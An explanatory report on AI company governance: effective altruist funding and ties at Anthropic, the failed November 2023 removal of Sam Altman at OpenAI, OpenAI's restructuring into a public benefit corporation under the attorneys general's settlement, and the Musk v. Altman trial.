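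The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. It was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then effective altruism's best-known backer. Two of his close colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also took part, and Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Bankman-Fried's companies put in about $500 million, roughly 70% of what Anthropic raised in the two rounds. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time.

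Anthropic might have struggled to find the money elsewhere. According to Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table*, venture capital firms turned it down for years because they thought its unusual structure and preoccupation with safety made it a bad investment. As of October 2026, none of them owned more than 2% of the company, partly because Anthropic didn't want any one investor to have too much control. Moskovitz could argue that OpenAI would have existed without Open Philanthropy's $30 million, but it is much harder to argue that Anthropic would have become a frontier laboratory so quickly without money from people close to effective altruism.

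FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. Anthropic had already received the money for its shares, but the shares now belonged to FTX's bankruptcy estate, which had to repay customers and other creditors. The estate sold the shares to investment firms in 2024, about two-thirds of them for $884 million in March and the rest for roughly $450 million a few months later. In total, it received about $1.3 billion for shares that had cost $500 million.

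The stake was about 8% of Anthropic when the estate sold it. Even if later share issues had reduced it to 2%, it would have been worth $26 billion on Anthropic's first day of trading, when the company's outstanding shares were valued at $1.3 trillion. But the estate needed cash for its creditors and could not have counted on such a rise. The sale also meant that the largest early investment by an effective altruist gave the movement no lasting influence over the company.

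### How close the founders were to effective altruism

Dario Amodei found effective altruism through GiveWell after his father's death in 2006, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal profile. He wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog and was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early, was the 67th. But both signatures were more than ten years old by 2025, and at least one other early signatory has since turned against effective altruism. The seven founders more recently promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which shows that they take giving seriously but not which causes they will choose.

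The personal ties are just as close. Daniela Amodei married Holden Karnofsky in 2017, and their wedding website described both of them as "excited about effective altruism". Askell used to be married to William MacAskill. More than half of Anthropic's founding team lived at some point in the house the Amodeis shared with Karnofsky, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Marrying or living together doesn't prove that people agree, but the wedding website is strong evidence of the couple's views in 2017.

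Evidence about the rest of the staff is mostly anecdotal. Many early and senior employees have called themselves effective altruists or worked for the movement's organisations, but this doesn't show how common such views are among the company's thousands of current employees.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, also had ties to effective altruism. In early 2025 its members were Zach Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl, the head of Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had long supported. Robinson was clearly connected to the movement, and Shah had also spoken at several of its conferences. The case for linking Bahl to it is weaker, because she was working in global health before effective altruism existed.

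### The dispute over the label

In 2025 Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism. She said she was not the expert on it, didn't identify with the terminology, and thought it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, listed most of the connections described above and called it dishonest to suggest that they were weak. The critic wrote that the founders didn't have to call themselves effective altruists, but could have said that many people at Anthropic were motivated by the movement's principles. The critic argued that evasiveness about facts anyone could check made it harder to trust the company when more was at stake. Others were particularly unimpressed that someone married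 to Karnofsky had said they were not an expert. Some readers thought it unfair to quote a couple's wedding website against them, while others thought people building such powerful technology should expect such scrutiny.

The two women also had defenders. Being married to an expert doesn't make someone an expert, and one reader pointed out that the whole dispute was about 44 quoted words in an article that itself described Anthropic's links to the movement. On this reading, they truthfully denied belonging to a community but didn't deny sharing some of its ideas.

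An Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist replied that many colleagues did too. The employee thought Anthropic was "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though vastly less so than the movement's own organisations. The employee also thought that the quotations were rather misleading on their own and that the company should be less evasive, but had some sympathy for people facing a journalist who might look for their most damaging remarks. The employee added that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also came from effective altruists.

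The critics were right about the impression the remarks gave, even if each remark is literally defensible. A reader who knew only Askell's answer would not have guessed that the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism helped choose Anthropic's directors. The critics' wider claim, that Anthropic deliberately distanced itself from effective altruism, is harder to establish from two short answers, though the company had a motive after the fraud at FTX. Freedom Bunker reports that Dario Amodei has also said, since Bankman-Fried went to prison, that he doesn't consider himself an effective altruist.

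Daniela Amodei later described the relationship more accurately, comparing it to having views that overlap with a political ideology but no political affiliation. Some readers attributed the change to the ridicule that followed the Wired article, but agreed that the new wording was more accurate.

Effective altruists helped provide Anthropic's first money, many of its early staff and much of its reasoning, but they have no way to make the founders listen. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the seven founders together direct a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on key corporate matters. The trustees now include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published a week after Anthropic went public, described the company's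 break with the safety movement as acrimonious.

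## The failed removal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's charity dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive of the company it controlled. By Tuesday night he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The directors clearly had the legal power to dismiss him, but the dismissal did not last once staff and investors opposed it.

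### Who could dismiss whom

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left during the year and were not replaced. The Verge Today (2026) reports that four of the remaining six signed a unanimous decision on 16 November.

| Director | Position | Decision of 16 November | On the board after Altman's return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Took no part | Not until March 2024 |
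| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chairman of the board | Took no part | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | For dismissal | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | For dismissal | Yes |
| Helen Toner | Strategy director of a Georgetown University research centre | For dismissal | No |
| Tasha McCauley | Entrepreneur | For dismissal | No |

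OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without a meeting or warning. The same board governed the charity's subsidiaries, so it could also replace the chief executive. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by then, according to Fortune (2023), but had no vote.

Removing Altman required four of the board's six votes, so any one of the four directors who voted for it could have blocked it. Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board met that condition after directors left in 2023.

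### The evidence against Altman

Toner testified that one starting point for Altman's removal was Sutskever's decision to confide in her. She said the directors saw "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, and "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

At least one outside director, most likely D'Angelo, then asked Sutskever for screenshots. Sutskever sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo as a disappearing email. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also wrote a memo about Brockman.

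Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever checked very little of what she told him. He wrote, for example, that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, based on Murati's report of a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive. He never asked Lightcap about it. He suggested people the directors might want to interview, but did not know whether they had interviewed them. He said in 2025 that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

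Murati has since supported one of the more serious accusations in sworn testimony. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testifying that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, and that she did not believe this was true. This appears to be an episode from Sutskever's memo. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was always candid with her, she replied "Not always", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*.

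Altman told the court that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report that when Musk's lawyer put the directors' accusations to Altman, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it. Murati now runs a competing company, which is a reason to treat her evidence with some caution. Sutskever runs one too, but he owned about $7 billion of OpenAI's stock when he testified, so he had little to gain from damaging its chief executive.

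### From Friday to Tuesday

Altman learned of his dismissal a few minutes before it took effect. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023), but gave no examples. It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. It expected Brockman to stay at the company, but he resigned within hours, and three senior researchers left with him. Lightcap assured employees that malfeasance was not the reason for Altman's dismissal, which left them more confused about why the board had acted.

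That weekend OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her reply follows from OpenAI's own documents, which gave the charity a duty to humanity. A director who believed that the company had become dangerous could not treat its survival as the aim. Sutskever agreed that Toner could be right in extreme circumstances, but he did not think the circumstances that weekend were extreme enough.

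The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had contacted the other first. He remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei in which Anthropic expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive director and that none of the others opposed the idea, though he himself was "very unhappy about it". The journalist Drew points out that the deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of the company he had left three years earlier. Microsoft might have vetoed the merger anyway.

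On Sunday Altman was negotiating to return, with Nadella as mediator. Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces the messages Altman and Murati exchanged that evening. She told him the directors would not take him back, didn't care if everyone quit, and wanted a new chief executive in place that night. Altman asked whether they would accept Microsoft buying OpenAI. The board chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, after two other candidates reportedly turned down executive jobs.

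Shortly before midnight, Altman wrote to Murati that the best chance of getting the company back was a petition in which everybody said they would quit and join him. If that failed, he wrote, "we have a new thing and the compute and the ip", meaning the computing power and the intellectual property. He had mentioned a letter from the team earlier that evening, so the petition may not have been his idea.

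On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group, and would also take other OpenAI staff. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever was among them, and later called his signature a "Hail Mary" to save the company from destruction, according to Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*.

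Many of the signatories had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, which gave staff a strong reason to want him back, and it went ahead after he returned. It is not clear from the letter how many signed for that reason. Some admired Altman, and others may have signed because nearly all their colleagues had. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him. Sutskever denied worrying about his own equity that weekend.

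By Tuesday night the two sides had settled. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman of a three-member board with the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. Investors had reportedly put Taylor on a list of possible directors over the weekend. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and he accepted an investigation into his conduct. The old board had won some concessions but failed in its only original aim, which was to remove him as chief executive.

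### Did effective altruism cause the dismissal?

OpenAI's lawyer made much of the case for blaming effective altruism in her questions to Sutskever. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, whose former head, Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's, and a month later she was the director keenest on giving Anthropic control. McCauley's ties to the movement are less clearly documented. When Altman asked Murati what the directors wanted, she answered, "Just not your hand on agi", which sounds more like a worry about the future of humanity than about how the company was managed.

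Toner told an interviewer that Altman responded to the paper by lying to other directors to get her off the board (Fortune, 2024). By then, she said, the board was already talking about dismissing him, and all four directors had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Sutskever recalled that he thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that he had at one point supported removing Toner.

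Sutskever seems to have acted on his own views rather than for a faction. He wrote the memo, had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, and opposed the merger with Anthropic. Asked about the conditions Dario Amodei had once set for staying at OpenAI, he said he thought they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. He also had his own grievances. Altman had reportedly reduced Sutskever's role that October, and Sutskever believed Altman had told him and another senior researcher conflicting things about how the company would run.

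D'Angelo's vote is even better evidence, because he was a technology executive who had not come up through effective altruist organisations. He probably asked for the memo, and he voted with the others. Toner and McCauley had two of the board's six votes, as did Sutskever and D'Angelo, so neither pair could have removed Altman without the other.

The outside review also suggests that the dispute was not about safety. The new board appointed Taylor and Summers to oversee the review, and they chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it (OpenAI, 2023). Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's summary, they found that the decision resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also concluded that the old board's public statement accurately described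 its reasons and that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The last two findings are compatible, because a board can dismiss someone even when misconduct doesn't compel it to. But outsiders can't assess the review properly, because OpenAI released only the summary (OODA Loop, 2024). The two directors in charge of the review had joined the board under the settlement that restored Altman, though Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. The summary's most favourable finding for the old board, that it had told the truth about its reasons, is the one the new directors had least incentive to include.

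The safety and candour explanations overlap. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. If that is true, he was not candid about safety, and a director who expected OpenAI to build AGI would have found this much more alarming than one who saw it as an ordinary software company. Effective altruism may therefore have made trust in the chief executive more important to Toner and McCauley. It may also explain why Toner could contemplate the company's destruction, but it does not explain why Sutskever assembled the evidence or why D'Angelo found it persuasive. It is therefore wrong to say either that the movement caused the dismissal or that it had nothing to do with it.

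### What the board could not control

The directors never lost their legal powers. If they had refused to resign, the charity would still have controlled the company, its models and its name, and could have kept appointing chief executives. But the company's value depended on people and resources that the charity did not control.

OpenAI's employees were free to quit, but a threat to quit together is usually weak because the people leaving need somewhere to work, and AI researchers also need an enormous amount of computing power. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so it could offer the staff jobs where they might soon resume much of the same work. Altman had made this point in one line of his message to Murati.

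The board could not afford to defy Microsoft and most of the staff, because donations could not pay for frontier research. It would have had to find a new investor or cloud provider for a company with almost no employees or money.

Each of these threats made the others stronger. Microsoft had a licence but needed the researchers, who knew how to build the next model. Without Microsoft, the researchers would have needed months to find enough computing power and might have joined different competitors. Financial Express reports that Google DeepMind and Musk's companies were already trying to recruit them.

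Microsoft's offer also changed what the board could achieve by holding firm. To a director who believed that Altman should not control AGI, letting OpenAI collapse might have made sense if the staff had simply dispersed. But if most of them had followed Altman to Microsoft, the board would have lost control of their work, and he would have been building AGI with the same colleagues inside an ordinary company, with no charity above him, no cap on investors' returns and no Charter.

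Nobody knows how many of the 745 employees who signed the letter would have left. Signing was much easier than changing jobs, and the board gave in before anyone had to choose. Microsoft might also have taken longer than Altman expected to rebuild what OpenAI had. The threat was credible enough to defeat the board, but it might not have succeeded if the directors had held out.

### Did the directors defeat themselves?

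Murati mainly blames the directors' handling of the dismissal. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and she testified that he was "creating chaos" and had sometimes deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Yet she wanted him back. She thought the board had not followed a trustworthy process and that OpenAI faced a "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

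Much evidence supports her view. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without notice to key stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, a surprising misjudgement after eight years of working with them. The directors had no permanent successor ready, and the interim chief executive they chose was soon working to reverse their decision. Altman said they also asked him on Saturday to come back, then turned him away on Sunday.

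Some of this secrecy was reasonable. Brockman chaired the board and was Altman's closest ally, and the four other directors would have lost their majority if Altman had won over any one of them. Consulting Microsoft or a large group of executives would probably have alerted him. But the directors no longer needed surprise after noon on Friday. They could then have described two or three incidents to the staff, with names removed, but they did not. They may have wanted to protect Murati and other employees who had confided in them, or they may have realised how little of the memo they had verified. For four days, Altman's supporters made their case almost unopposed.

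A fuller explanation might have kept some employees from signing, but the lack of one doesn't fully explain why the removal failed. Murati and Sutskever, the two people inside the company who knew the evidence best, both sided with Altman once everybody else seemed to be leaving, although neither had decided that the accusations were false. Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports that Sutskever voted to reinstate Altman because he feared the company might collapse, and in 2026 he still testified that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal".

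Events at OpenAI resembled a bank run, in which even depositors who trust the bank withdraw their money because they expect others to. The board's silence probably helped start the run, and better preparation might have prevented it. But the staff also had somewhere else to go, and a board can survive a badly handled dismissal when they don't. Under this structure, any serious mistake was likely to defeat the board, and inexperienced directors had to avoid making one in their first real confrontation with the company.

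When WilmerHale's review ended in March 2024, Altman rejoined the board and three new outside directors were appointed. OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a board committee on its mission. These changes might help a future board learn about misconduct sooner and investigate it properly. They did not make the company less dependent on Microsoft or give its employees a reason to stay if the directors dismissed Altman again.

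## How OpenAI became a public benefit corporation and what its charity kept

Less than a year after Altman's return, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors. As Ebrahim explains in The Conversation, the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional for-profit company, in which investors could own shares with no cap on profits. The charity's board could still refuse the conversion, but the company would then owe its investors $6.6 billion.

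### The first plan

In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The profit cap was probably the main obstacle, since new investors, at a valuation of $157 billion, were paying far more than the first investors had and could expect a lower cap on their returns.

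OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a PBC that would have ordinary stock and run the whole business. The charity would hire its own staff and work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, says the plan would have made the charity a minority shareholder and taken away its control over the company, its claim on profits above the cap and its special role if OpenAI built AGI. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their authority over the company, because they supervise charities and can reach a charity's company only through the charity's powers over it.

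In return, the charity would have received stock worth about $30 billion, according to press reports in January 2025, or between 9% and 19% of OpenAI, depending on which of two valuations one uses. OpenAI said in its December announcement that it planned to make the charitable mission the new company's public benefit, so the critics' further complaint that it had not committed to this seems unfair.

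### Why the plan changed in May 2025

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Opposition grew over the following months. Musk was already suing, and more than 60 civil-rights groups, labour advocates, foundations and other nonprofits formed a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI. A Vox article, *Is OpenAI's new foundation a $180 billion distraction?*, also lists competitors, Nobel Prize winners and effective altruists among those who scrutinised the plan.

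In its April 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain pointed out that building AGI is not OpenAI's mission. OpenAI's articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the critics considered control over how AGI is developed essential to that purpose. If they were right, paying the charity more to give up control would not have solved the problem, because the charity could not use the money to buy that control back.

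On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. This account is self-interested but plausible, because the two could have gone to court to block the conversion and no other opponent had comparable power. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect itself from a takeover by Musk. In February the Financial Times had reported that it was considering special voting rights for the charity for that purpose. Such rights protect a company's directors from outside shareholders whether or not the directors use them for the mission.

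The critics were not satisfied, partly because OpenAI still intended to drop the profit cap. A week later, Not For Private Gain also objected that a PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the company's certificate of incorporation created one. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) replied that many of the critics' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". But the final settlement included a version of the duty the critics had asked for, so the attorneys general seem to have shared some of their concern.

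### The October 2025 settlement

The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring in exchange for about 20 commitments. OpenAI signed California's terms on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced its own the next day.

The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company's stock. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, through special shares called Class N. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, issue other shares that can vote on directors. The Foundation's power comes mainly from these rights rather than its 26% stake, although Ebrahim concludes that the charity's board has in effect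 given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

The other shareholders gained one power over the board. A two-thirds vote of the shares can remove directors, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months. If the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares must vote for it to pass. The Foundation still chooses the replacements for any directors removed.

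On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) still considered this the most important concession in its later review of the settlement. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require changes or stop a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receive the same information as its directors.

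The reach of the mission-only rule depends on what counts as safety and security. OpenAI set out the committee's authority in a September 2024 document that it has not published. The rule clearly covers a decision to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The settlement does not specify whether it also covers lobbying against a safety law, or selling AI systems that would give one customer enormous power. In such cases the directors may be free to balance the mission against profit, as the directors of any other PBC would.

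The settlement also gives the attorneys general more regular contact with OpenAI. Senior executives must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which Delaware law would not require. Before the Foundation agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, it must give California 21 days' notice and pay the state's reasonable costs of reviewing the proposal. But the agreement does not let Bonta veto the change, and it leaves the Foundation's board to decide whether the Foundation should ever give up its Class N shares.

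### What the charity gained and lost

The outcome lies between the old structure and the plan of December 2024.

| | 2019 to 2025 | First plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over the company | Charity's board governs it | Minority shareholder only | Foundation appoints directors and can block unsafe releases |
| Mission ahead of profit | Always | No | On safety and security only |
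| Control of AGI | Reserved for the charity | None | No right beyond the powers above |
| Charity's financial claim | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly $30 billion in stock | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

Whether the charity got a good deal depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Under the cap, the charity might never have received much money, whereas it now has stock that is already worth a great deal. But if AGI made OpenAI worth many times the most it could have owed its investors under the cap, the charity would have received most of the excess under the old rules, while roughly three-quarters would now go to other shareholders. The founders created the charity with that kind of success in mind. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps that applied in 2025, so outsiders can't calculate how valuable the company would have to become before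 the charity would have been better off under the old rules.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, its value would have to grow from about $500 billion to $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant will bias the safety committee towards speed, since the committee belongs to the organisation that would receive the shares. A catastrophe that destroyed OpenAI would make the warrant worthless, so the incentive to accept risks is strongest when the harm would fall mainly on other people.

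The charity's loss of control over AGI may matter more than the money. In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's licence did not cover them, so the charity could have decided not to sell AGI at all. Under the new terms, Microsoft's rights include AGI. The Foundation can still stop a dangerous release, but it has no general right to keep a safe and very profitable AGI off the market, even if selling it would serve humanity badly.

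Other conversions left the charity more independent. Ebrahim gives the example of Health Net, a Californian nonprofit health insurer. When it became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a separate foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that similar deals in the 1990s created the California Endowment and other foundations, each with its own governance. Those foundations mainly had to protect money for health care. A wholly independent OpenAI Foundation would have been freer to criticise the company but, unlike them, would also have needed a way to stop a dangerous model.

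### Mission statements from 2016 to 2024

OpenAI's charity has to describe its mission every year in a public tax return. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison collects the wording from each return and shows how it changed.

| Tax years | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity "as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
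| 2018–2019 | No promise to share openly, or to build AI as part of a larger community |
| 2020 | No "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity; OpenAI itself will develop and deploy safe AI |
| 2022–2023 | AI that "safely" benefits humanity |
| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

The headline of Gioino (2026), *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, is slightly wrong, since six versions make five changes. The word "safely" appeared in only two years' returns, but every version before 2024 mentioned safe AI somewhere, so the latest edit removed safety from the mission statement altogether.

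The promise of openness disappeared first, from the tax return for 2018, the same year OpenAI warned in its Charter that it would publish less. The clause about financial return lasted much longer, although it had been hard to defend since OpenAI took on investors in 2019. Altman signed the tax return that omitted it on 17 November 2025, three weeks after the settlement abolished the profit cap. By then, keeping the clause would have made the statement plainly misleading.

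Ebrahim reads the latest edit as putting profit first, and also wrote in February 2026 that the board had apparently abandoned its safety mission and that the two attorneys general had allowed it.

The shorter sentence is too old to support this reading. It comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which predates the capped-profit company. Not For Private Gain's letter quotes the same purpose from the charity's articles of incorporation, as amended in April 2020. OpenAI's tax returns and its articles therefore described the mission differently for several years, until the 2024 return matched the articles. Willison notes that the tax authorities can use the statement in a return to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission, so the wording can matter legally. But the settlement refers to the mission in the articles, which the edit to the tax return did not change.

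However, the Charter followed the short sentence with a promise to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". OpenAI copied only the first sentence into the mission box of its tax return, the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, and moved the safety language to the description of the year's work, which still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity". It therefore seems unlikely that OpenAI was deliberately rejecting safety.

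Ebrahim's worry about accountability is more serious, because the settlement requires directors to consider only the mission when making safety decisions. A director who wanted to release a risky model could therefore cite the mission and argue that delay would deprive humanity of new medicines. That argument would be harder to make if the mission contained the word "safely".

The Charter partly fills the gap. Delaware's terms have the company use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, including long-term safety and the promise to help a safer rival. California's terms only require the company to publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain welcomed the Charter's inclusion, but noted that the promise about rivals does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

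### Musk v. Altman

While the attorneys general negotiated, Musk was trying to have a court undo the change. In a federal lawsuit filed in August 2024, he accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had used charitable gifts for other purposes. He also accused them of unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them breach the trust. He wanted up to $150 billion in damages for the charity, Altman's removal and an end to the for-profit structure.

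The trial in Oakland took three weeks in April and May 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's gifts had come without conditions, that nobody had promised him a permanent nonprofit, and that he was trying to damage a competitor to his own AI company, xAI. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Brockman revealed his stake was worth about $30 billion. The stake shows how much the founders had to gain from the company Musk was challenging, though it is not by itself evidence of a broken trust.

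The size of Musk's gifts remains unclear, though this did not affect the trial's result. AP and other reports of the trial give $38 million, less than the roughly $44 million in his complaint. Wikipedia mentions an earlier count in which only $15 million could be traced to him. Some of the money passed through an intermediary, so the counts may differ in which payments they attribute to Musk, but none of the reports explains the gap.

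The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for breach of charitable trust, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for a third claim. If the harm to Musk came earlier, he was too late. OpenAI said he should have known long before, since he stopped donating directly in 2017 and OpenAI created the company in 2019. Musk said the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and, in his account, OpenAI removed its profit caps. His claim about the caps is doubtful, because they formally ended only with the 2025 restructuring.

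On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jury did not get past the first question on the verdict form, so it never decided whether Musk's dealings with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust or whether the two men had breached it.

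OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, insisted that the finding was substantive and "not a technical decision." Dismissing a case because it came too late does not establish that the defendant behaved properly, though Savitt was right that lateness can reveal something about a plaintiff's motives. Molo's confidence that he would have won on the merits is equally untested. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes a colleague who said during the trial that most legal analysts thought Musk's case was weak.

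Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact and had substantial evidence for its decision. It is unclear whether Musk has filed the appeal. The appeal reported in July is from a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

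The verdict left the attorneys general as the most important outside enforcers of OpenAI's mission. They have their own agreement with OpenAI, and the dismissal of Musk's claims does not stop them from enforcing it.

### One board in two roles

The settlement's weakest point is that nearly the same people run the charity and the company it is meant to oversee. At first, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, two bankers who joined in July 2026, sit on both boards.

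OpenAI had a year to add a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who was working at OpenAI and advising Open Philanthropy when Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant. His appointment clearly meets Delaware's terms. California's oddly worded terms call for one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. "Current" could mean someone who was already a director in 2025 or someone who is a director when the year ends.

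*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, finds that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, and suggests that Christiano's appointment was a public relations response to a serious safety incident that summer. The timing makes this plausible. But in November 2025 Not For Private Gain had listed a new director with relevant expertise as one of five signs that OpenAI was taking the structure seriously, and few people have more relevant expertise than Christiano. OpenAI may have appointed him in response to bad publicity and still have made a good choice.

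Even with one good appointment, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so a vote to dismiss the company's directors would need support from people judging themselves or their closest colleagues. These nine also now have different duties in each role. As Foundation directors they must put the mission first, but as company directors they may weigh it against profit, except on safety and security. OpenAI has promised them annual training on the difference. This may help a director who is confused about the duties, but it would do much less to correct one who has come to see the company's success as the mission.

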